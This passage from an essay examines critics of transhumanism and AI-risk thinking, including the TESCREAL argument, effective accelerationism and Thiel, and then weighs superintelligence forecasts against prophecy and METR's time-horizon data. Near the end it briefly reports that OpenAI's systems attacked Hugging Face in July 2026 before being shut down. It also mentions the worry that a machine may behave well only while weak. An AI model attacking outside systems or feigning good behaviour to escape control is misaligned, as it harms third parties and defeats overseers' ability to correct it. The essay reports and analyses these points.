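Gleiberman also accuses Bostrom of sliding from "if" to "then", a habit that the philosopher Alfred Nordmann had criticised in discussions of nanotechnology. A writer first says that a certain machine might kill everyone if someone built it. The writer then argues that governments must act now because nobody can prove this won't happen, and no longer mentions the "if". Officials then have less time and money for problems that already exist.

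One of Nordmann's examples is a 2003 passage in which Bostrom wrote that we had no good reason to dismiss the possibility of smarter-than-human machines within fifty years, and that it deserved serious attention. This is a poor example because Bostrom presents such machines only as a possibility. You don't need proof that your house will burn down before you buy insurance, only a rough idea of the risk and the price. Nordmann's objection is stronger against expensive measures, which a bare possibility cannot justify.

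Some critics worry that superintelligence draws attention away from other problems, without suspecting that the policy arguments disguise something else. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence gets too much of the debate when highly capable models already need governing. Grba (2025), an artist and scholar, observes that speculation about superintelligence influences the AI industry as well as academic work on existential risk. This gives companies a reason to favour the subject, even if the academics are sincere.

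### Effective altruism and its money

According to Gleiberman, newcomers to effective altruism first hear about helping poor people in distant countries. Those who become more involved learn that most of the people who will ever live are in the future, so preventing extinction would do even more good. She regards this view, longtermism, as the argument in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" under another name.

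Longtermists did build on Bostrom's paper, and many of the movement's early thinkers had been transhumanists or knew them well. But the malaria programmes seem unlikely to be a disguise, because donors who follow GiveWell's advice still spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on such work, far more than a disguise would require. A simpler explanation is that the movement includes people with different priorities.

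Gleiberman also examines the grants of Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, which gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. She says that OpenAI's products later set off an industry-wide race to build larger models. Open Philanthropy also gave nearly $3 million to a group at MIT that maps brains, work she describes as the first step towards digital minds, and more than $8 million to research on reversing ageing. The ageing grant is the clearest sign that an old transhumanist aim had survived, since the brain maps could just as well help people with Alzheimer's disease.

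Gleiberman's suspicion about OpenAI is partly justified, since money given for safety may well have helped to speed up AI. But she allows that the acceleration may have been inadvertent, in which case the money was not a Trojan horse. She also describes safety researchers and the people who make AI more capable as a good cop and a bad cop working towards the same end. Seven months after her paper appeared, two directors with ties to effective altruism joined in dismissing Sam Altman as head of OpenAI. The board said he had not been candid with it, so the dispute was not simply about safety, but the dismissal is still some evidence against her view that the two groups are working together.

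### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres broadened the criticism in a 2024 paper. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space and remake it, and the rationalists here are the community around Less Wrong. Torres wrote in Truthdig that they had promoted longtermism for about a decade.

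The paper tries to explain why so many companies want artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do most of what human minds can do. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by the research institute that Gebru founded, the paper argues that much of the motivation comes from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper's history of eugenics in two waves. In the first, reformers and governments tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. In the second, which began late in the twentieth century, new biotechnology offered parents the prospect of choosing their children's traits.

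Transhumanism has a direct link to the first wave of eugenics through Julian Huxley, who gave the movement its name and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Critics also point to a message that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' email list in 1996, in which he called black people less intelligent and used a racial slur. He apologised for it in January 2023. The message is evidence about attitudes on that list, but it doesn't show whether his later arguments about risk are sound.

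The claim that eugenics explains why companies want AGI is harder to support. An investor who has never heard of cosmism can still want a machine that does everyone's job. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* reports that Gebru and Torres mean the people driving the race, not everyone who works on AI. This makes the claim more plausible, but those people also have commercial reasons, and we cannot tell from the paper's history how much each reason matters.

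Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. They argue that engineers can test a bridge because they know what it is for, but nobody has defined what AGI is for, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe. They say researchers should build systems for definite tasks instead. Laboratories can check a general system for particular dangers, such as helping people make weapons, but a system that passes may still fail in a way nobody thought to check. Yudkowsky has a related worry that a machine might behave well only while it is weak. Gebru and Torres are two of his harshest critics, but all three reach nearly the same conclusion, that nobody should be building such a machine now.

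### Ali on race and existential risk

Ali gives race a more central place. His 2019 article connects the fear of existential risk with "White Crisis", the anxiety that white people feel when others contest their dominance. He suggests that the "world" whose end they fear is the order that Europeans created by conquest after 1492. Europeans used to treat other peoples as less than human. Now that those peoples are winning recognition as human, he argues, transhumanists propose to become more than human, which would keep white people ahead.

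Ali thinks this analysis applies to Hughes's democratic transhumanism as much as to the libertarian kind. In a footnote answering Hughes, he maintains that race war is real and already under way, and that saying so is not a conspiracy theory.

Some of Ali's evidence concerns who takes part in the field. In 2017 the British edition of *Wired* ran an article on "Earth's Guardians", people working to prevent global disasters, with a photograph of six of them, all white Europeans. The field does lack diversity, and this probably affects which dangers its members notice. Ali's larger claim is that a threat to white dominance helps to give transhumanism its urgency. He doesn't test this claim by checking whether people who are not white worry less about AI, or whether the worry follows racial politics more closely than it follows progress in AI. He does call White Crisis a contributing factor rather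 than the sole cause, and he allows that the strategy may be merely rhetorical.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism from within

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were studying existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge when they circulated the first version of their critique, *Democratising Risk*, in 2021. They said that some colleagues had argued against publishing it, partly because it might put off funders. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that researchers have built the values of a small group into the definition of existential risk, though they do not allege a plot.

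Cremer and Kemp call the dominant view in existential risk studies the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism with strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total amount of well-being. Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, and only some of those are total utilitarians. Of the 760 transhumanists who answered the 2007 survey, 90 per cent were men.

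Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view can be true. But they argue that because we don't know which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to let a few people use their favourite theory to decide which risks everyone must run.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then take a long time to decide what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that Ord defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's potential, so we cannot know that we are safe until we have some idea of what that potential is. They accept that extinction would destroy it under almost any idea of what it is, but other cases are harder to judge. For instance, a transhumanist would see slowing technology down as a danger, while someone else might see it as a precaution.

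These critics would therefore separate how likely extinction is from what makes a future good. Confusing the two has already misled the public. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, and journalists repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although his figure also included disasters that people would survive.

Cremer and Kemp also reject asking which single danger could kill everyone. Climate change might never do so directly, but it could cause famines and wars that leave societies unable to cope with a pandemic. They think this question favours AI because people know too little about it to rule out such a scenario yet. A field that works this way, they warn, "will end up writing science fiction". But AI could also be a real danger that we don't know enough to recognise, and we have no past disasters to learn from. Their point works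 better as a warning against confident rankings than as a reason to rank AI lower.

Critics' political worry is that measures meant to reduce the risk might themselves be harmful. Bostrom has explored whether humanity might need extreme surveillance to stop individuals from using very destructive technologies, and an authoritarian government could take over such a system. Ord considered AI the greatest risk of the century, yet his book recommended research on making AGI safe rather than delaying or stopping it. Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of people to deliberate about these choices. A citizens' assembly can help decide how much danger to accept and what to give up to avoid it, though it cannot determine by voting how dangerous AI is.

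### Guilt by association

In 2023, Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a researcher later at Vanderbilt University, answered the TESCREAL argument in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They object that the acronym lumps together philosophies that contradict one another and leaves out the left's tradition of futurism. The two were still disputing it in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Hughes was less wary of drawing connections between people and money when he earlier blamed Thiel's donations for helping the Singularitarians dominate transhumanism. But he has good reason to complain when critics count him and the people who defeated him as one movement.

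Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, likewise denies that there is a single movement and says that Torres mistakes philosophers' thought experiments for things they want. Shared membership in a group is evidence that one person may have influenced another, but not that they agree. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, for instance, carried on their long dispute on a blog they both wrote for.

The critics' documents establish quite a lot, but some of the conclusions go further:

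| What the documents show | What some critics infer |
|---|---|
| Hughes publicly advised transhumanists to support safety and fairness | Concern about safety is a disguise |
| Longtermists built on "Astronomical Waste" | Helping the poor was a way to recruit people to transhumanism |
| One foundation paid for AI safety research, part of OpenAI's early work and research on ageing | Its safety grants are a way of promoting the same technologies |
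| Huxley was a eugenicist | Eugenic ideas explain much of the desire for AGI |

The inferences in the right-hand column could be true, but Gleiberman cites no document in which people agree to hide their aims. Many of her best quotations come from websites where the same people announced those aims. You could fairly say that effective altruists emphasise malaria when they talk to the public, as most organisations emphasise whatever people like best about them.

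Some defenders have applied the critics' own method to them by tracing the origins of their arguments. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the complaint about millenarianism to twentieth-century Christian arguments about determinism and postmillennialism. This history may be accurate, but the origin of a criticism doesn't determine whether it is sound.

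Many people who are not transhumanists also fear AI. In 1951, decades before transhumanists had an organisation, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Steve Bannon, who campaigns against transhumanism, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

### Whether safety advocates want superintelligence built

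Gleiberman says that effective altruists think halting or banning work on superintelligence is misguided. But Yudkowsky, whom she counts among the subculture's founding thinkers, had called for a worldwide ban on training the most powerful systems before she published in April 2023.

Soares is an even better test, because she cites him as someone who thought it would be a tragedy never to build AGI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky ask governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence, including developers who promise to be careful. He may still hope that people will build a safe one someday, but he was willing to delay it indefinitely for the sake of safety. That is hard to explain if safety was only a way of getting it built.

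Her description fits Anthropic's leaders much better. She lists the company among the organisations that the movement's donors have funded, and it builds some of the most capable AI systems while warning about their dangers. Its leaders argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful companies should be at the front. This argument relies on the assumption of inevitability that she criticises, which suits the company's commercial interest in selling AI.

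People who worry about AI safety disagree about whether to build superintelligence. If a critic counts both stopping AI and building it as parts of the same strategy, no behaviour could refute the critic's theory.

### Fuller's case for taking risks

Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, complains that worrying about existential risk is un-transhumanist. In his view, people who want to become more than human have to accept the danger that comes with it.

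In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), Fuller and Veronika Lipinska took up Max More's "proactionary principle", under which decisions about a technology should consider the harm of holding it back as well as the harm of using it. They expected the dispute between risk-takers and the cautious to replace the one between left and right. Unlike the Extropians, they gave the state a large role, in which it would encourage people to take part in risky experiments and compensate those who were harmed. They also wanted to recover parts of eugenics, which makes them a much clearer example of what Gebru and Torres criticize than most people who worry about AI.

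This reasoning is reasonable for an experimental drug, because the volunteers consent, doctors learn from the failures, and the state can support anyone who is injured. But most of the people endangered by a machine that might kill everyone have not consented, and nobody would be left to learn from the failure or collect compensation. If humanity took ten gambles in turn, each with a 90 per cent chance of a splendid result and a 10 per cent chance of extinction, it would have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving them all.

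Bostrom shares more of Fuller's ambition than the complaint implies, and differs from him mainly over how much to stake on it.

### Effective accelerationism

In 2022 a group of mostly pseudonymous writers on Twitter began calling themselves effective accelerationists, mocking the name of effective altruism. The best known, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

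They started from a speculative idea in physics, that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to form structures that use it up faster. They saw life, markets and artificial intelligence as stages in this process, and concluded that people should help it along. They had no special attachment to biological life and expected intelligence to move into other materials to reach the stars.

Even if nature tends to use up energy, it does not follow that we should want more of this. People put out forest fires, for example, although fires use up energy very quickly. The accelerationists also said that nobody could stop the process. If that is true, it is unclear why they needed to promote it.

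The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought the movement money and attention. According to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, his Twitter profile for a while described him as a "TESCREAList", so he willingly adopted a label that others used as an accusation. In the essay "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), he compared supporters of AI regulation to the Baptists who sincerely thought alcohol was wicked and the bootleggers who made money from its ban during Prohibition. He also said that the people who fear AI had all the marks of a millenarian apocalypse cult.

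Companies sometimes lobby for rules that hurt their smaller rivals, so it is sensible to ask who gains from regulation. But Andreessen's firm invests in AI and gains from the absence of regulation, and neither interest is evidence of how dangerous AI is. He dismissed the danger because a machine is not alive and so will not want to kill us. But Yudkowsky's argument only requires a machine to pursue some other goal without caring about us.

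Andreessen went further in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October. He listed "existential risk" among the ideas of the enemy, along with sustainability and tech ethics. He also wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and that such deaths are a form of murder.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AI would have saved all of them. A year's delay in developing AI would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, because 0.75 per cent of 8 billion people is 60 million. If AI would have saved only a tenth of them, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough. Andreessen can ignore this calculation only because he thinks AI poses no risk of extinction.

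Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in November 2023 that he agreed with Andreessen about most technologies but not about AI, which he thought might displace humans as the most capable species. He proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". It calls for speeding up technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, that make it easier to protect others than to attack them. The proposal is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, and Buterin shares the accelerationists' dislike of concentrated power.

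In a comparison that appears on DAIR's page, Torres sees effective accelerationists and effective altruists as much closer than they admit. Both often hope that intelligence will spread through space. But they disagree about whether governments should restrain AI in the meantime, and most people have more at stake in that disagreement than in whether intelligence eventually spreads through space.

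By August 2025 Andreessen's firm was helping to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI laws. Its backers evidently think that politics can slow AI down.

### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who had helped fund Yudkowsky's early work on safe AI, gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025. According to recordings obtained by newspapers, he said the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be someone who wanted to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples.

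In Christian tradition the Antichrist gains power by deceiving people, and Thiel thinks someone could now do this by talking constantly about nuclear war, climate change and AI. Frightened people would accept a world government that promised "peace and safety", a phrase from 1 Thessalonians. That government would suppress technology, and nobody would have anywhere to flee. Thiel grants that the technologies are dangerous but is more afraid of the global authority that people might create to control them.

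In an interview that June, the columnist Ross Douthat pointed out to Thiel that the kind of surveillance and military technology he invests in would be very useful to a ruler who wanted to control the whole world. Thiel said that this was obviously not what he was doing. But tyrants can misuse tools whatever their makers intended, and Thiel himself makes this argument against people who want to regulate AI.

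Attempts to identify the Antichrist have a poor record. Ali recounts that the twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore saw the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist figure, and that Martin Luther later identified the papacy as the Antichrist. The label also makes compromise very difficult, because people who believe their opponent is the Antichrist can hardly negotiate over policy details such as how many data centres to inspect.

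Thiel's political worry doesn't depend on the theology. Bostrom also counts a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp fear that emergency powers meant to prevent extinction could lead to one. But a treaty doesn't require a world government. Countries have agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and to let inspectors into nuclear plants, while remaining independent. An agreement on AI could limit what inspectors may see and let countries withdraw, though each of these protections would also make cheating easier.

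## Whether forecasts of superintelligence behave like prophecy

Critics have compared both people who fear superintelligence and people who hope for it to believers awaiting the end of the world. We can check one part of the comparison, because many of these people have published dates for when they expect superintelligence to arrive.

In 1818 William Miller, an American farmer who later became a Baptist preacher, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 25 years. When that did not happen, his followers settled on 22 October 1844. After that day passed too, some of them decided that the event had taken place in heaven. A forecast of superintelligence would resemble this prophecy if the forecaster picked a date he could hope to live to see, postponed it when it failed, or retreated to a claim that no event could refute. The forecast might still come true, but the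 forecaster's confidence would be poor evidence that it will.

### The Maes–Garreau point

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, an MIT researcher, noticed that some of her male colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into machines. For a talk in Austria in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared them with the years the forecasters would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later wrote that the years matched in every case. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar hope among the people he met while writing a book about radical technologies.

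Kevin Kelly (2007), a founding editor of *Wired*, named the Maes–Garreau point after Pattie Maes and Joel Garreau. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, he defined it as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. For someone with *n* years left to live, that date is *n* − 1 years away. Kelly proposed as a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within this limit.

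Maes had not kept her data, so Kelly and a researcher gathered new predictions of the Singularity. Half of the predicted dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100, which is a much weaker pattern than Brooks remembered. A 40-year-old who has excellent reasons to expect something in 20 years also expects to live to see it. Kelly's own explanation was fairly innocent, that people find it hard to picture the world after their own deaths.

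If people predict that the Singularity will arrive just in time to save them, their predictions should depend on their ages. A 30-year-old should expect it in about 50 years, and a 70-year-old in about ten.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They worked at the institutes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had founded, so they were examining their own side's forecasts. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when the prediction was a range.

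For 55 of the predictions, the forecaster's date of death could be estimated. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the expected death. If the predicted dates had fallen at random within thirty years of it, we would expect about nine.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a different test on a later version of the data. The correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, so age explains about 0.03 per cent of the variation. But as AI Impacts points out, human-level AI does not by itself save anyone from death. Mind uploading might, so Maes could have been right about the people she studied. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and takes many pills to try to reach 2045, may be one of those people. Wishful thinking explains Yudkowsky's forecasts less well, since he expects superintelligence to kill him.

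### Why human-level AI often seems about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another old suspicion, that forecasters tend to put human-level AI about two decades away. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. A date in that range is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can hold the prediction against them. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's.

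That last conclusion came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The 62 "expert" predictions were apparently those that relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison, depending on whether they had given reasons for that prediction. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error because he and Armstrong had shared their data.

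Armstrong then counted again by occupation, for Grace's article:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The cluster is real, although the numbers are small, and the people with the greatest stake in the idea contribute most to it. Their hopes may have biased them. But people who already think such a machine is near are also more likely to spend their careers on it, and people who expect nothing for a century seldom publish a date. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most of them seem to have expected human-level AI later than 2014, but Armstrong and Sotala counted his whole survey as one prediction. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has complained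 that most later surveys also have a strong sampling bias.

A forecaster can also keep postponing a date honestly. Suppose that each year there is a 3 per cent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence. In any year before that happens, the chance that it arrives within the next 23 years is about half, so a sensible forecaster would have said 2003 in 1980 and would say 2049 today. But this forecaster should not be very confident of any date, because there is also a 14 per cent chance of success within five years and a 22 per cent chance that it takes more than fifty. Kurzweil could not defend a postponement in this way, because he claims to read his dates off a trend, and the time left until such a date should shrink as the years pass.

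Armstrong and Sotala had expected the forecasts to be poor before they looked at the data. Experts judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody had ever built the machine they were forecasting. The accuracy of a forecast also depends much on whether building the machine requires "grind" or "insight". Managers can estimate how long a large engineering project will take, but mathematicians rarely say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly writes in *The Singularity Is Far* that even the greatest mathematicians could say almost nothing useful about when problems such as Fermat's Last Theorem would be solved.

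AI progress since 2012 has depended heavily on larger models and more computing power, which is closer to steady effort than to new insight. This makes forecasting from trends more reasonable than it looked then, though we don't know whether the remaining steps to superintelligence can be made the same way.

### What happened to the early dates

| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome by October 2026 |
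|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not by 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky's institute, about 2000 | An AI that surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity in 2045 | Open |

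James Hughes summarised Vinge's forecast as 2023, thirty years after the 1993 paper. But Vinge had given a range ending in 2030, so that nobody could accuse him of always placing the Singularity thirty years away. In notes for a talk in July 2010, he reported that friends were asking whether we were on schedule. He replied that the Singularity was still the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe, and kept the same range. He died in 2024 without having pushed the range back. Events could also have refuted him well before 2030, if computer hardware had stopped improving early in the century.

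In the same notes he answered people who called the Singularity a "Rapture of the Nerds". One route he foresaw was a world full of tiny, networked sensors and processors, which he thought resembled animism more than the apocalypse. He concluded that you could find religious analogies in every direction.

Kurzweil has kept to 2029 for 27 years. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by then. To pass, it must convince judges over hours of conversation that it is human. Few prophets have agreed in advance on a date, a test and a stake. His prediction that humans will merge with their machines by 2045 is much harder to judge, because people could agree on everything that had happened by that year and still disagree about whether it amounted to merging.

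Kurzweil's shorter-range forecasts give some idea of his reliability. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined those he had made in 1999, many of them for 2009. Volunteers judged a little over 40 per cent of the predictions for 2009 true or mostly true, whereas Kurzweil had given himself 86 per cent. The volunteers' figure is respectable for detailed predictions ten years ahead, but the gap suggests that forecasters shouldn't assess their own predictions.

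Yudkowsky's predicted dates moved earlier over time. In January 2001 a correspondent recalled that Yudkowsky had first said 2035, then 2025, and now 2008. Yudkowsky replied that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 had come to seem ridiculously late. He believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of linked computers, and he had cut his estimate of the computing power it would need by a factor of 1,000 or more. Nanotechnology was also advancing faster than he had expected. He was far too confident in his own design, but someone protecting a prophecy from failure would hardly bring its date forward by 27 years.

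Some of Yudkowsky's early dates were goals. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005, because he wanted to reach the Singularity before nanotechnology arrived, but he said explicitly that this was not the most likely date. *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had offered a "hoped-for timeline" in which his institute would borrow the world's spare computing power in July 2007 and announce that it was testing an AI. Kevin Kelly nevertheless listed him as predicting 2005, though it is fairer to say that he had a plan and didn't come close to carrying it out.

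Yudkowsky has since become reluctant to name a year, and in his interview with Scientific American he spoke of an unknown deadline. This is more honest if he doesn't know, but it also means that nobody can prove him wrong by waiting. He did make one dated bet, in 2017, with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100 upfront, because Yudkowsky could not collect after winning, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. We can't judge from such a small sum how firmly he believes in the date.

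### Festinger's flying-saucer group

People who expect believers to ignore failed dates often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes a group led by Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and said beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe her.

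According to the book, neither the flood nor the saucers came, and Martin announced that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. Members who had avoided attention then began eagerly looking for converts. The book attributes this to what Festinger called cognitive dissonance. People who have given up a great deal for a belief find it very painful to admit they were wrong, so they may defend it harder than before and seek reassurance by persuading others.

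The University of Michigan unsealed Festinger's papers in early 2025, according to Bunk, and they give a rather different account. Thomas Kelly's *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025) shows that the group had been recruiting for months. Martin said her aliens had told her to spread the news, and her follower Charles Laughead, a physician, had written to editors and tried to win over students.

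The psychologists also treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a friend spent more than an hour explaining their beliefs to a man who had come to sell them cemetery plots, and the book includes this in its account of a period of little recruiting. But it presents her hour-and-a-half lecture to an air force sergeant on 18 December as an example of energetic recruiting.

Riecken helped produce the reaction he was studying. The group revered him as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failed prophecy he criticised Martin's first explanation, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied passionately that he had given up nearly everything and could not let himself doubt. Martin wrote the message about the reprieve only after Riecken came back in and declared that his doubts had gone. Kelly says that Martin later recanted and the group dissolved.

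He also cites studies of Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses in which a failed date weakened belief or recruitment. Scholars who think most groups survive such failures may have been misled, because groups that fell apart are harder to find and study. A reader of *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* commented that Festinger's own team fits his theory very well, since they saw their prediction fail and then spent years promoting it. That may be true, but we can't judge from one team how common the reaction is.

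We therefore can't assume that Singularitarians will cling to a date when it fails. By 2008 Yudkowsky had given up the plan behind his early dates, and he later asked people to treat anything he had written in 2001 or before as someone else's work. He still believed that superintelligence was coming. This was reasonable in one respect, because that belief didn't depend, as the early dates had, on a guess about how easily he could build an AI.

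### Forecasts late in 2026

In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer gave even odds by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many of the researchers had no settled view.

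*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2050 among its experts, and by 2047 among people with excellent records in forecasting other subjects. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, since the system must outperform nearly all professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

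The institute says recent results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Participants in a tournament it ran in 2022 also underestimated progress. Experts on AI gave a 9 per cent chance, and the skilled forecasters 2 per cent, that a machine would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025, two laboratories announced that their systems had done so.

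Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts and can revise them at any time. In July 2026, their median date for the first general AI system was October 2032, whereas in 2020 it had been several decades away. The July 2026 median for a weaker kind of general AI was August 2028. Forecasters can explain their reasoning in comments, but the median has no single set of reasons behind it.

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons in much more detail. In April 2025 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleagues released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. At the end of that year they published a new model and pushed back their forecast dates for the automation of programming by several years. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved those dates earlier, largely because the length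 of the tasks AI systems could handle was growing faster than they had assumed.

These revisions differ from those of Miller's followers, who could only postpone their date. People who respond to evidence should sometimes move their dates later and sometimes earlier, and nobody should be able to predict which. By that standard, the surveys and Metaculus did worse than the AI Futures Project, because their dates mostly moved earlier for several years. This suggests that the forecasters had been too slow to respond to events.

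### What measured progress supports

The evidence that persuaded Kokotajlo and his colleagues came mainly from METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The following month, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could establish only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours.

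METR calculated in January that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. In March it corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. Several later estimates of the doubling time were about four months.

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 16 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, models will reach year-long tasks in the middle of 2028. If it goes back to doubling every seven months, they will reach them in the spring of 2030. Both dates are close to Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, which many people found absurd when he first made it.

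But this extrapolates well beyond anything METR has measured. METR has too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. A system that succeeds half the time may also be useless for work where a single mistake has serious consequences. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers it can score, while a researcher spends much of a year deciding what to work on and whether the results mean anything. The trend is good evidence that software engineering is changing very quickly, and some evidence that human-level AI is near. It is much weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion, which would also require each improvement to make the next one easy enough to find.

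The speed of progress is also evidence about when superintelligence will come, but it is only weak evidence about what superintelligence will do. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2035, and a 25 per cent chance that it would then end ageing for people now alive. Together these give a 5 per cent chance of rescue from old age. If METR's results persuade this person to raise the first figure to 60 per cent, the chance of rescue becomes 15 per cent. The same change would triple the estimate of a pessimist who agrees about timing but expects superintelligence to kill everyone. The results can't settle the disagreement between the two, because nothing METR measured bears on the 25 per cent.

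We can check the promise of immortality against how long people live. Longevity escape velocity, which Kurzweil expects by about 2035, requires life expectancy to rise by at least a year every year. In the countries where people lived longest, life expectancy at birth rose by about three months a year from the mid-nineteenth century to the end of the twentieth, and the rise has since slowed. AI might change that, but its ability to write excellent software has not yet done so.

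The certainty of doom also needs its own evidence. Faster progress gives the pessimists one more reason to worry, because it leaves less time for safety research. But Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the claim that nobody will know how to give a superintelligence good goals, and researchers can test parts of that claim only by studying what AI systems do when they have a chance to escape control. Some evidence of this kind came in July 2026, when OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face. The attack was alarming and makes his claim more plausible, but people were still able to shut the systems down.

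## Whether politics can change the outcome

A forecast that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 can be right only if nobody stops it. Vinge thought nobody could stop it, because a country that banned it would only let someone else get it first. Bostrom and Hughes thought governments could at least make its arrival safer. Yudkowsky used to think a few programmers had a better chance of doing this than any government, but since 2023 his institute has been asking governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence.

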